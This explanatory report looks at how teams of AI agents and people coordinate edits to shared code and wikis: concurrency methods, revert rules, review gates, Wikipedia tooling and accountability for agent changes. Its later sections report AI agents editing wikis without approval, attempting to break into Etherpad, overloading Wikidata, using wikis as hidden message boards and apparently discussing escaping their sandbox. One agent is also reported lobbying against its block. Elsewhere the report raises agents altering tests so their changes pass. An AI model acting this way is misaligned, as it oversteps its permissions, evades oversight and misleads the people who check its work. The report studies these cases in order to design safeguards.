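No merge failed. Three programs took less time in parallel and three took more, with results ranging from 21% faster for a noughts-and-crosses game to 39% slower for a program that animates algorithms. Pugachev notes that in the slower cases the parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code, and that they were usually faster per character. But working in parallel may have caused the extra code, because agents that can't rely on each other's work may write more than the program needs.

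After inspecting 60 runs, Pugachev also estimates that 5% to 10% of runs had semantic conflicts. The same paper gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 10% or less, so the true rate is unclear. The study did not compare CRDTs with locks or any other method.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, added explicit coordination to a CRDT. Their agents could claim files, send messages and see what the others were doing. The system refused a second claim on the same file, but it did not stop an agent from writing to a file without a claim. Cho and Lee give a simple reason for having claims. If *N* agents each pick one of *K* files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

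1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With five files, that is 20% for two agents and 81% for four.

In their main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger with at least 15 files. Another AI model scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with separate copies, merged later | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
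| Two agents with a CRDT | 11 | 0.575 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 7 | 0.588 |
| The same, with claims and messages too | 14 | 0.669 |

The gap between the full system and separate copies is too large to be due to chance. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Cho and Lee's conclusion that explicit coordination matters more than the CRDT is therefore plausible but not proven. Quality also fell as the team grew, to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

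The strongest result is that pairs of agents using the full system gave up less often than single agents. Across four tasks and three models, a single agent wrote a small stub and stopped in 31% of runs, compared with 5% for the pairs. Part of this difference comes from having a second agent, because if two independent agents each gave up 31% of the time, both would do so in only about 10% of runs.

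Cho and Lee argue against strict locks because agents fixed bugs in each other's files in two of the six runs they read closely. They also found slightly higher scores in runs where agents changed files they hadn't claimed. But that analysis counted files that nobody had claimed, so it doesn't show that agents do better by editing files others have claimed.

### Telling the agent what changed

Databases block or restart a transaction because it cannot repair itself. An agent often can, so Lyu and colleagues propose advisory control, in which the system reports a clash and leaves the repair to the agent:

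1. The system puts the agents in order before they start, say A before B, and records what each one reads.
2. B reads the orders file at 10:00 and writes the report.
3. At 10:08, A saves the change to cents. The system sees that B relied on the old version and sends B the new one.
4. B decides what this affects. The discount can go ahead as planned, but the report has to divide by 100, so B changes one line.

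The fixed order prevents endless repairs. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Editing at the same time, both write 4. If the system told each agent about the other's change, both would then write 2, then 1, and so on forever. With a fixed order, only the later agent has to respond. x stays at 4, the later agent corrects y to 2, and no further repair is needed.

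If A's change arrives after B has changed the same thing, the system may undo B's change and put the two in the right order. Every tool that changes something therefore needs a way to undo that change. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, has to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to clash, with ten trials of each. Half were office tasks, and half were repairs to a live computer cluster:

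| Method | Result | Speed relative to taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Correct in 13% of trials | About 1.5 times |
| Two-phase locking | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04 times |
| Optimistic, with a full restart | 0.95 restarts per trial, 83% more tokens | 0.93 times |
| Advisory | About 5% less often correct than taking turns, 15% more tokens | 1.4 times |

In one of the pairs, agent A had to repair services that were running a faulty version of a program, while agent B set up a trial copy of one of them. Without coordination, A listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and B then copied the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy stayed faulty. This is the same kind of problem as the missed sales report. With advisory control, B learned of the repair and corrected the copy 6.4 seconds after A's change. Under the optimistic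 method, B took about 29 seconds to start again and redo the work.

The speed advantage is convincing for these tasks, but they involved only two agents and no shared codebase, and this example took about 50 seconds even when the agents took turns. The agents had to do everything through tools that declared what they read and changed, whereas coding agents often run arbitrary commands. An earlier system that tried to work out what agents had read missed 74% of it, according to Lyu and colleagues.

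The method also relies on the agent's judgement. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received the notice and wrongly decided it didn't matter. Still, sending notices seems a better use of messages than negotiating plans, because notices describe changes that have already happened. In the simplest tests by Xia and colleagues, an accurate description of about 130 tokens cut the average number of failures from 2.5 to 0.04.

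Retries added much less overhead in Khan's tests than in those of Lyu and colleagues. In Khan's sessions, locks raised token use to as much as 1.6 times the normal level with one model and 2.3 times with the other. An optimistic method had no clear effect on token use except on one set of tasks, where it added about 8%. Retries probably added less in Khan's system because a clash wasted only one step of reading, generating and writing, while Lyu and colleagues restarted the whole task. If so, agents can use optimistic control without wasting much work, as long as they save small pieces often.

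For the shop's program, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Are both changes to `total()` safe? | Is the report correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the orders file | Yes | Only if B reads the file after A's change |
| Two-phase locking | Yes | Yes, if A's search for callers also locks the places it searched |
| Version check on the file being saved | Yes | Only by luck |
| Version check on every file read | Yes | Yes if A saves first, otherwise perhaps not |
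| CRDT | Usually | Only if B notices A's edit |
| Advisory control | Yes | Yes, if the system recorded what B read and B judges the notice correctly |

For two agents with closely connected changes, the best evidence supports a single hand-off. It worked almost as often as giving one agent both requests, and the agents used hardly more tokens than when they worked at once. But a hundred agents would need almost 17 hours to each take one ten-minute turn on a file, so larger teams have to edit at once. Checking versions when an agent saves is the best-tested way to do that on real code. Advisory control could be better if it works as well on a codebase as it did on the cluster.

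### A revert rule for agents

None of these methods settles a disagreement. Suppose B's instructions say that `total()` must keep returning euros because an accounting program depends on it. A and B can then keep undoing each other's changes to the function, even if they obey every lock and pass every version check.

Agents can get stuck in a loop even when they share a goal. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) describes teams of agents that merged all their repairs without checking the combination. In one case, the program alternated between containing both agents' fixes and containing neither. Apparently each agent added the same missing step, saw that the program now did it twice, and removed it. In the 11 runs with conflicts like this, merging everything solved none, while checking each merge before accepting it solved all 11.

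Volunteers deal with repeated reverting by limiting it, expecting editors to talk, and bringing in someone else if that fails. A version for agents could work like this:

1. An agent may undo or replace another agent's lines once. It has to record which instruction or failing test made this necessary.
2. The system then closes those lines to both agents and gives each of them the other's full instructions. They have to propose a version that satisfies both. The rest of the code stays open.
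3. If they can't agree, or if anyone reverts the lines again after they reopen, a third party decides. This can be the planner if it assigned both tasks. If the instructions came from different people, those people or someone they both accept should decide.
4. The decision goes into a comment beside the code and, where possible, a test.

In the example, the third party might keep `total()` in cents and add a function called `total_in_euros()` for the accounting program. The test would stop a later agent from "correcting" either function.

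Unlike Wikipedia's three-revert rule, which applies to each editor, this one applies to the disputed lines. It also has no 24-hour window, because agents could fit hundreds of edits into a day. While the lines are closed, the last version that passed all the tests should stay in place, even if it isn't the latest. Otherwise agents would gain from being the last to save. Mediratta and colleagues found that when agents could see the edit history, the same agent succeeded more often if it moved last.

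Researchers have tested some related ideas, but not the rule itself:

| Part of the rule | What tests with agents show | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on reverts | A second turn for each agent cost more and did not help | Any limit on reverts |
| Exchange of instructions | Sharing full requests at the start helped a great deal on contradictory tasks | Sharing them after a revert |
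| Third party | A lead agent can combine two agents' work | A judge for disputed lines |
| Decision beside the code | STORM's agents left comments, but nobody tested these separately | A decision that later agents must follow |

The exchange of instructions has the most support. Requiring open-ended discussion would probably do little, since messages alone made little difference. Agreement isn't enough either, because in some failed runs Mediratta and colleagues saw agents agree on a correct design and then each leave the merging to the other. The rule should therefore name one agent to write the agreed version.

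The case for having a third party settle clashes rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) proposes that a human decide whether to accept a change, make an exception for it, have an agent redo it on the current code, or undo it. Its two examples are hypothetical. Hall advises whoever decides to ask what each agent was trying to protect before choosing a fix. The decision must also still apply after an agent is replaced, because an agreement between two agents does not automatically bind a replacement for either one (*Relic*, 2026).

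The main risk of limiting reverts is that bad changes stay in place. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a simulated user edited the code in ways that conflicted with the agent's task. Across nine models, those that challenged the edits more often tended to lose less performance (rank correlation 0.80). A rule that made agents reluctant to undo changes could therefore make the code worse. To avoid this, the first revert should carry no penalty, and undoing a change that breaks the build should never count towards the limit.

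## Should changes be checked before they go in, or undone afterwards?

Locks and version checks stop contributors from overwriting each other, but they don't stop changes that are wrong. A project can put up a gate, a check that a change must pass before it enters the shared artifact, or it can let everything in and correct the bad changes later. A gate keeps errors out but delays the good changes too. Correcting changes later avoids this delay, but until someone fixes an error, readers see it and other contributors build on it.

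### What each approach costs

By Lin's count, Cursor's browser team made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak. If each takes three minutes to check, checking them all before they go in would require 50 reviewers working in parallel, whether people, agents or machines running tests. Forty reviewers could check only 800 an hour, so the queue would grow by 200 an hour. After ten hours, a new change would wait two and a half hours. Even 50 reviewers would be too few in practice, because they would never catch up after a busy spell.

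Later correction has its own arithmetic:

errors in the work = bad changes per hour × average hours until someone fixes one

Suppose 2% of the 1,000 changes made each hour are bad. The work then contains about 10 errors at any moment if they are repaired after half an hour on average, and about 960 if repairs come after two days.

With the same 2%, checking every change before it goes in takes 150 minutes for each bad change stopped. Leaving aside the delay and any errors the checks miss, this is worthwhile only if letting a bad change in would cause more than 150 minutes of extra work or equivalent harm.

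### Reviewing edits before readers see them

Several Wikipedia editions have tried a review system called FlaggedRevs. It publishes edits by trusted users at once and holds all others until a volunteer with review rights approves, rejects or improves them. Meanwhile, readers see the last approved version. German Wikipedia, for example, automatically trusts an account after 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

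Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared the 12 months before and after 17 editions switched the system on, allowing for each edition's existing trend. The table gives the immediate change in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures:

| Monthly measure | Editors without accounts | First edits from new accounts | All editors |
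|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| Share of edits reverted | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | no clear change | no clear change |

The fall in visible bad edits is large, but it follows almost directly from hiding edits from readers until someone reviews them. The second row is more surprising, because the researchers had expected people to take more care once they knew someone would review their edits, and there is no sign that they did. But FlaggedRevs doesn't tell editors whether a reviewer accepted their work, so they had little to learn from.

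People without accounts edited less. Tran and colleagues write that this result doesn't survive a correction for running several tests, but it apparently does, because their table gives a p-value of 0.003 and their corrected threshold is 0.00625. The review system had a tiny effect on whether newcomers returned. Among people who registered but whose first edits never appeared, the model predicts that about 67% would return within 60 days, and the system lowered that by about 2%. The other measures showed no clear change, but the study could easily have missed changes smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

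The waits behind these averages also vary widely between editions. German Wikipedia has almost 20,000 reviewers, and an edit by someone without an account waits a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia has 2,422 reviewers, and the median wait is more than 13 days. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, stopped installing the system on more editions because of technical problems and the staff time it took. Checking edits first seems to do little harm where there are enough reviewers, but a two-week delay defeats much of the purpose of a wiki.

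### When a clean-up bot went offline

English Wikipedia mostly corrects errors after edits go live, with help from bots. One of the busiest, ClueBot NG, reverts vandalism. It went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013).

While the bot was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. Fewer were reverted during that time, but other editors and tools eventually caught up. The clean-up therefore didn't depend on a single bot, but the delay exposed readers to more bad edits. By the formula above, doubling the average repair time doubles the number of bad edits on view, even if volunteers eventually remove them all.

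The average time a bad edit lasts can be misleading, though. A study in The Signpost (2009) found that half of all vandalism disappeared within four minutes, while some subtle cases lasted for months or years. If 99 bad edits last four minutes each and one lasts a year, the average is 3.7 days, which isn't close to how long any of them lasted. The errors that last longest are hard to spot, and a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each edit before it goes in would probably miss many of them too.

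### Fast rejection and the loss of newcomers

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) summarises research on the drawbacks of this speed. As Wikipedia grew rapidly between 2005 and 2007, its editors built tools for rejecting bad edits efficiently. One of them, Huggle, sorts new edits by how suspicious they look, and with one click a volunteer can revert an edit and send its author a ready-made warning. According to this research, the tools made newcomers' first experience impersonal and caused a steady decline in the number of editors.

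The research behind this claim drew 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Researchers and volunteers judged their first edits without knowing the dates. From 2006 on, the share of newcomers who meant well stayed about the same, but their treatment changed:

| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
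| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Newcomers who asked on the talk page about a revert were also less likely to get an answer if the editor had used a fast tool. Editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% on average.

The evidence that rejection discourages newcomers is fairly good, but the evidence that automated rejection discourages them more is weaker. Among well-meaning newcomers, a revert made with a tool was associated with 88% lower odds of staying than an ordinary revert, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 99%. The timing also casts doubt on tools as the main cause. They accounted for none of these newcomers' reverts at the start of 2006 and 40% in 2010, but the share who stayed had already halved by 2007. The Signpost (2020) suggests that decline may be part of a community's normal life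 cycle, because communities in many languages have grown and declined in similar ways at different times.

How a project rejects people's work may matter more than when it does so. A two-hour wait for approval is probably less discouraging than an instant warning from a stranger who never replies. In an experiment with Huggle, small wording changes to its warnings seemed to keep substantially more newcomers contributing.

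Rejection doesn't discourage agents, so a company whose agents do all the work can ignore this problem. An open-source project that receives work from both agents and people has to consider it, because a rule strict enough to hold back the agents may also discourage people whom the maintainers hope will join them.

### Scoring edits by machine

Volunteers can't check every edit. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that checking the 290,000 edits made each day across all Wikipedias, at ten edits a minute, would take 483 hours. A program that safely excludes 90% of them from review cuts that to about 48 hours.

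ORES is a service that does this kind of sorting. Its developers train models on edits that volunteers have labelled, for example as damaging or not. When someone saves an edit, a model estimates the probability that it is damaging, usually in about a second. ORES itself doesn't revert anything. Other tools use the score to put suspicious edits at the top of a volunteer's list, and bots can act on it directly.

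That choice matters a lot, as the results for one model on 19,445 English edits show:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 412 | 331 |
| Not damaging | 713 | 17,989 |

A volunteer who reads only the 1,125 flagged edits saves 94% of the work and finds more than half of the damage. But a bot that reverted every flagged edit would undo 713 acceptable edits to remove 412 bad ones. Lowering the score at which the model flags an edit would catch more damage but also flag more acceptable edits. In an analysis of German Wikipedia on Wikimedia Phabricator, a newer model flagged edits that scored above 0.56, a threshold chosen so that it wrongly flagged 15% of the edits nobody had reverted. That error rate might be acceptable for listing edits for a person to check, but not for automatic reverts. According to another Wikimedia Phabricator discussion, one version of this model is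 biased against people without accounts, so it is more likely to flag their good edits.

### Letting a community define what the model judges

A model also needs a definition of what it is looking for. Dutch Wikipedians had debated how to grade articles since 2004 and had defined only the best and worst levels. They didn't want to copy the English scale. Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, describe how developers and editors worked out a scale and a model together:

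1. The developers built a first model on a deliberately rough scale of A to E. Length alone defined the middle level, C.
2. Volunteers commented on 100 of its grades. One wrote that an article seemed to meet the rule for a C but deserved a D, partly because it had only one source. The editors then wrote a second scale, which required at least one source for a D or above.
3. Three people graded each of another 100 articles, and they disagreed about 56. The discussion showed that some had applied the source rule very strictly. The editors relaxed it and moved it up to level C.
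4. The developers trained a third model on 160 articles. It graded 80.8% correctly.

Editors could also see the model's grades while browsing and report odd ones on a dedicated page. A volunteer led a weekly discussion of the reports. Sometimes the model was wrong, and the developers fixed the model. Sometimes the model had applied a bad guideline correctly, and the editors changed the guideline. In other cases the model and the guideline were both right, and the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding.

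This is the participants' own account of one project, and their model grades whole articles instead of blocking edits. But the procedure would suit a team of agents. When an agent's change fails a test, the code or the test may be wrong, or the agent may have misunderstood the task. An agent that can edit the tests might alter a correct one so that its change passes. It would be safer for the agent to report the test as a strange duck and have someone else decide.

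### Tests, merge queues and proof checkers

For code, the usual gate is a set of automated tests. Running them on each branch isn't enough, because in the shop's program A's rename and B's report both work until someone combines them. A merge queue tests the combination:

1. A and B finish, and their changes join the queue in that order.
2. The queue combines A's change with the main code and runs the tests. They pass, so the change goes in.
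3. The queue combines B's change with the new main code. The build fails, because the report calls a function that no longer exists.
4. B gets the change back with the error message, and the main code keeps working.

If the tests take three minutes, such a queue handles only 20 changes an hour. To handle 1,000, it could test them in batches of 50. If each change independently has a 1% chance of breaking something, about 60% of the batches pass. If the chance is 5%, only about 8% pass, and most of the queue's time goes to splitting failed batches to find the changes that broke something. Batching therefore works well only if agents test their changes before submitting them.

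Passing the tests also doesn't mean that the work is right. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of most test suites, including a hard one written for GCC, but it couldn't build every program or replace an ordinary compiler. For example, on one type of processor, Linux limits the code for an early stage of start-up to 32 kilobytes. The compiler could translate this code correctly, but the result was more than 60 kilobytes long and therefore useless. The result would have passed a test that checked only what the code did. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one.

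Proof checkers are much stricter, since they reject a proof that is 99% right. The proof checker Lean is close to ideal for checking changes before they go in, because it is automatic and exact, though the meaning of the theorem needs a separate check. Lean also needn't hold up the rest of the team, since agents on Prove2Me can build on lemmas that nobody has proved yet.

### Living with a small error rate

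Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct. According to Lin, a typo or a changed function could then stop the whole team, because many workers left their own tasks to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor had already removed its integrator, and it then relaxed this rule too. Agents could now commit code with small errors and leave them for another agent to fix soon afterwards. Lin found that errors stayed few, and suggests keeping a separate "green" branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a copy of the code and repairs whatever is still broken.

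Carlini moved in the opposite direction, adding stricter tests late in the project to stop commits that broke existing code.

The two projects checked for different things, which helps reconcile their experiences. Cursor required everything to work, so one agent's mistake could block hundreds of others, while Carlini required only that a change not break what already worked. Carlini's rule may give most of the protection with much less waiting, although neither project tested both rules on the same code. Cursor also had hundreds of agents and Carlini had 16, so each delay in checking held up more work at Cursor.

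The better choice depends on how well a program can judge a change and on what an error does before someone fixes it:

| Shared artifact | Can a program judge a change? | What an error does meanwhile | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, apart from the meaning of the statements | Invalidates everything that relies on it | Strict gate |
| Code that nobody uses yet | Partly | Slows down other contributors | Quick tests, then repair, with a clean branch for releases |
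| Released software | Partly | Reaches users, who may not install the correction | Strict gate, with human review of risky parts |
| Encyclopedia article | Hardly | Misleads readers, but is easy to undo | Later correction, with review of sensitive pages |
| Live system or database | Partly | May destroy data for good | Gate for anything irreversible |

Correcting errors later also works only if someone notices them. Thousands of people read a popular article, so one of them will probably spot a mistake, and a broken build stops the next agent that needs it. But an error in a rarely used function may go unnoticed until a user runs into it, so new code that will rarely be used needs more checking before it goes in.

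### The load on open-source maintainers

In most open-source projects, a maintainer already reads each outside contribution before accepting it. This worked when writing a change took longer than reviewing it. An agent can now write a change in minutes, but reviewing it takes the maintainer as long as before.

Security reports have caused some of the worst trouble. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose team paid rewards to people who found security flaws. In July 2025 he wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real flaw. Three or four people looked at each report, often for half an hour or more. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours for every real flaw. Most of the mistaken reports were not obviously machine-made, so AI wasn't the only cause. The team stopped paying rewards at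 the end of January 2026.

Other projects restricted code contributions. In January 2026 tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, decided to accept AI-assisted pull requests only for problems its maintainers had already agreed to tackle. In February, GitHub began letting projects switch off pull requests or limit them to existing collaborators.

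Wikipedia had a similar problem earlier. Halfaker and Geiger report that its volunteers have sometimes closed off ways of contributing because there were too few people to review the results. For instance, new editors on English Wikipedia can no longer create articles directly.

Measurements of how well the new open-source rules work are hard to find. Refusing contributions from outsiders certainly reduces the load, but it also turns away people who might have become maintainers. Ending rewards is milder and discourages only those who came for the money. Ghostty's rule looks the most promising for code, because the maintainers reject a change before anyone has written it, when there is much less to read. If agents get better, the maintainers would still have a growing number of useful changes to review.

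## Who answers for a change made by an AI agent?

Some bad changes get through any project's checks, and someone then has to explain and repair them. A version history shows which account made a change, but not necessarily who controls the account. Even if the project finds out who does, that person or company may not explain the change or help repair the damage.

### A full history with nobody behind it

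Over six weeks in 2026, AI agents posted thousands of messages to DSEWiki, a German wiki. The site recorded every edit, and some came from accounts with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name, so outside researchers looked for better evidence. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, they traced 98.5% of about 17,000 suspected agent edits to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents computers to many customers. They also found related traffic from a service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT.

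This pointed strongly to OpenAI but gave the wiki nobody to hold responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports the company's admission that its agents used wikis as message boards. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI knew who controlled the accounts while the wiki could only guess.

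### The Wikimedia Foundation's findings

Reports of agents misusing other websites led the Wikimedia Foundation to investigate its own. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, published the results on 5 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes much of the statement, in which the foundation describes three kinds of activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated:

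- The agents edited wikis without seeking approval as bots. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which editors use for practice, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites.
- They tried to break into Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, and failed.
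- They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata. This traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May.

The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate with each other.

OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the Wikimedia Foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). It later said its investigation had not so far established that the activity affected Wikimedia's service in May, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026).

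The two accounts of the outage are compatible, because the foundation claimed only that the agents may have contributed to it. Business Standard goes further, saying the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption. The evidence that the agents made the edits is firmer. Greig (2026) notes in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the foundation published a list of the edits, and that OpenAI did not deny in either response that its agents had made them.

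*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Deckelmann's concern about the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The Wikimedia Foundation has a security team to do this, but many wikis don't. Even for OpenAI, finding out what its own agents did is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that the company was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

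The foundation asks that, at a minimum, website owners be able to identify AI systems easily and choose how to deal with them. An agent that named its operator with every edit would save volunteers most of the work of finding out who runs it. This would help with careless operators, but a malicious operator could omit the name or give a false one.

### An agent that argued its own case

TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia blocked in March 2026 for editing without approval, was much less secretive. It called itself Tom and had worked on articles about AI safety and other subjects. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent insisted it had chosen the topics itself and cited verifiable sources. It complained that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough to have made those choices".

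After the block, the agent could still write on its own talk page. It used the page to complain about an editor's conduct and asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing a formal complaint on its behalf, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Wikipedia then revoked that access too. On its blog, the agent called the block "fair" but portrayed the editors who had investigated it as hostile. It also told its story on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

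Good sources would count in favour of the articles, but editors can't learn from them whom to contact if the agent starts making mistakes. The agent could explain its edits but could not promise that its operator would change its instructions or fix its mistakes. If the operator had followed the bot policy, his name would have been on the account's page from the start.

The operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. According to Gizmodo, he also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so it is unclear how much of the public complaint was the agent's idea. But the operator was responsible for the agent's edits either way, so Wikipedia didn't need to settle how independent the agent was.

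### Wikipedia's rule on language models

Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist under its older rules on bots. On 20 March 2026, the English edition adopted a rule that also covers people who paste in a chatbot's text by hand. Editors may not use a large language model to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. They may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know both languages well enough to check the result.

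The rule exists mainly because language models often produce text that breaks Wikipedia's content policies, for example by inventing sources. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reports Jimmy Wales's view that newer models invent things less often but that the problem remains "very, very bad". Before March, editors were already responsible for any text they pasted in. The new rule lets volunteers remove such text without first checking every sentence.

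Enforcing the rule is harder, because the version history doesn't record how someone wrote a text. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), the volunteer Ellia Lebleu discusses unreliable citations and changing detection methods. Since September, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning probably catches newcomers who don't know the rule, but anyone trying to avoid detection can retype the text.

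Programs that detect AI-generated text from the writing itself make mistakes. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, then ran them on almost 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles. The detectors flagged about 5%. If the 1% error rate also held for the new articles, people wrote about 30 of the 150 flagged articles. Wikipedia's rule requires more than a suspicious style before editors impose sanctions.

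### Signing for code

Open-source projects have an older way of making a person responsible for each change. Since 2004, everyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel has had to add a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name and email address. By adding it, they certify that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The project introduced this requirement after a company claimed to own some of the code in Linux.

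Each maintainer who passes the change on adds another sign-off. A fix to a network driver might carry three, from its author, the driver's maintainer and the maintainer of the networking subsystem. If someone later questions where the code came from, the project can follow the names back to the author.

The Linux kernel's guide to AI coding assistants forbids agents to add a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify a contribution. The person who submits the code must review all of it, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model version.

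The extra line matters because a reviewer may want to check AI-written code differently. In 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin disclosed that a language model had written all of a patch that was accepted into the kernel under his name. He had reviewed and tested it, so someone did answer for the code. But other reviewers could not take the patch's origin into account because they had not been told about it.

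Other projects have made different choices:

| Project | Rule on AI-assisted code | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person reviews and signs it, with the tool named | Only a person can certify the code |
| LLVM, a set of compiler tools (January 2026) | Allowed if the contributor has read it and can answer questions about it. Agents may not act in the project without human approval | Maintainers should not be the first people to read the code |
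| QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware (June 2025) | Not accepted | Its copyright status is unclear |
| Gentoo, a version of Linux (April 2024) | Forbidden | Copyright, quality and ethical concerns |

QEMU uses the same certificate as Linux but rejects AI-generated code. Its maintainers reasoned that contributors can't honestly certify their right to submit code when they don't know what material the model drew on. The Linux kernel's maintainers leave that judgement to the person who signs. QEMU's rule is safer if courts restrict such code, but it also shuts out contributors who would have used AI carefully.

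A signature also doesn't prove that anyone read the code. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, one person can review 24 changes in an eight-hour day. Someone who runs a team of agents and signs 100 changes a day has taken responsibility for code they can't have checked. A project could limit how many unreviewed changes each person may have open, which would keep the number closer to what that person can read.

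Even that limit would be impractical for a company's own team of agents. Nobody could have read every theorem in the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It would be more realistic to record, with each change, the task it belongs to, the agent that assigned the task and the person who started the run. That person can't explain every line but can stop the team, correct its instructions and pay for repairs.

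### When one person looks like many

All these rules assume that a project can tell its contributors apart. On Wikipedia, people sometimes undermine this with sockpuppets, extra accounts used to mislead others, for example to get around a ban or to make one opinion look like several. Wikipedia allows people to have more than one account in some cases, and it requires bot operators to have a separate one for the bot.

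Suppose the Arbitration Committee has banned Hugo from editing about bridges. He opens two accounts, called Jonas and Lena, and uses both to argue that a bridge opened in 1931.

1. Greta notices that Jonas and Lena make the same spelling mistake as Hugo, edit at the same hours and cite the same obscure book. She reports them, with links to the edits.
2. If her evidence is good enough, a checkuser may look at technical data. Checkusers are a small group of trusted volunteers who can see the network addresses and browser details behind recent edits. Wikipedia normally keeps this data for about three months.
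3. The checkuser compares the accounts. A match is not proof, because people in one household, school or company may share an address.
4. An administrator weighs the technical evidence together with the behaviour, and blocks the accounts if both point to Hugo.

Software can help compare writing styles. Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013) trained a program on the comments of suspected sockpuppets, and it classified 53 of 77 Wikipedia cases correctly. Labeling every case "sockpuppet" would have been correct in 41. The improvement is far too small to justify blocking anyone automatically.

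Volunteers have still uncovered large operations. In 2015 they blocked 381 accounts in a case known as Orangemoody, in which paid editors had demanded money from people and businesses for publishing or protecting articles about them. The agents on DSEWiki gave themselves 3,700 different names in six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. They could do this without a person having to invent each personality or stay up at night to use it.

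Agents also weaken each kind of evidence that Greta and the checkuser relied on. An operator can tell each agent to write in its own style and edit at different hours. Agents run by different people may write alike because they use the same model, and may share IP addresses because they run on the same cloud service. Investigators could therefore fail to notice that one person runs several agents, or wrongly link agents that are unrelated.

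Counting votes can mislead even if nobody is cheating. Suppose nine reviewers vote on whether a change is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they are nine copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though the vote may be unanimous. Real copies will differ somewhat, so the true figure probably lies in between. A project that wants a second opinion should consider what new evidence each reviewer brings, such as another test or source, rather than how many agree.

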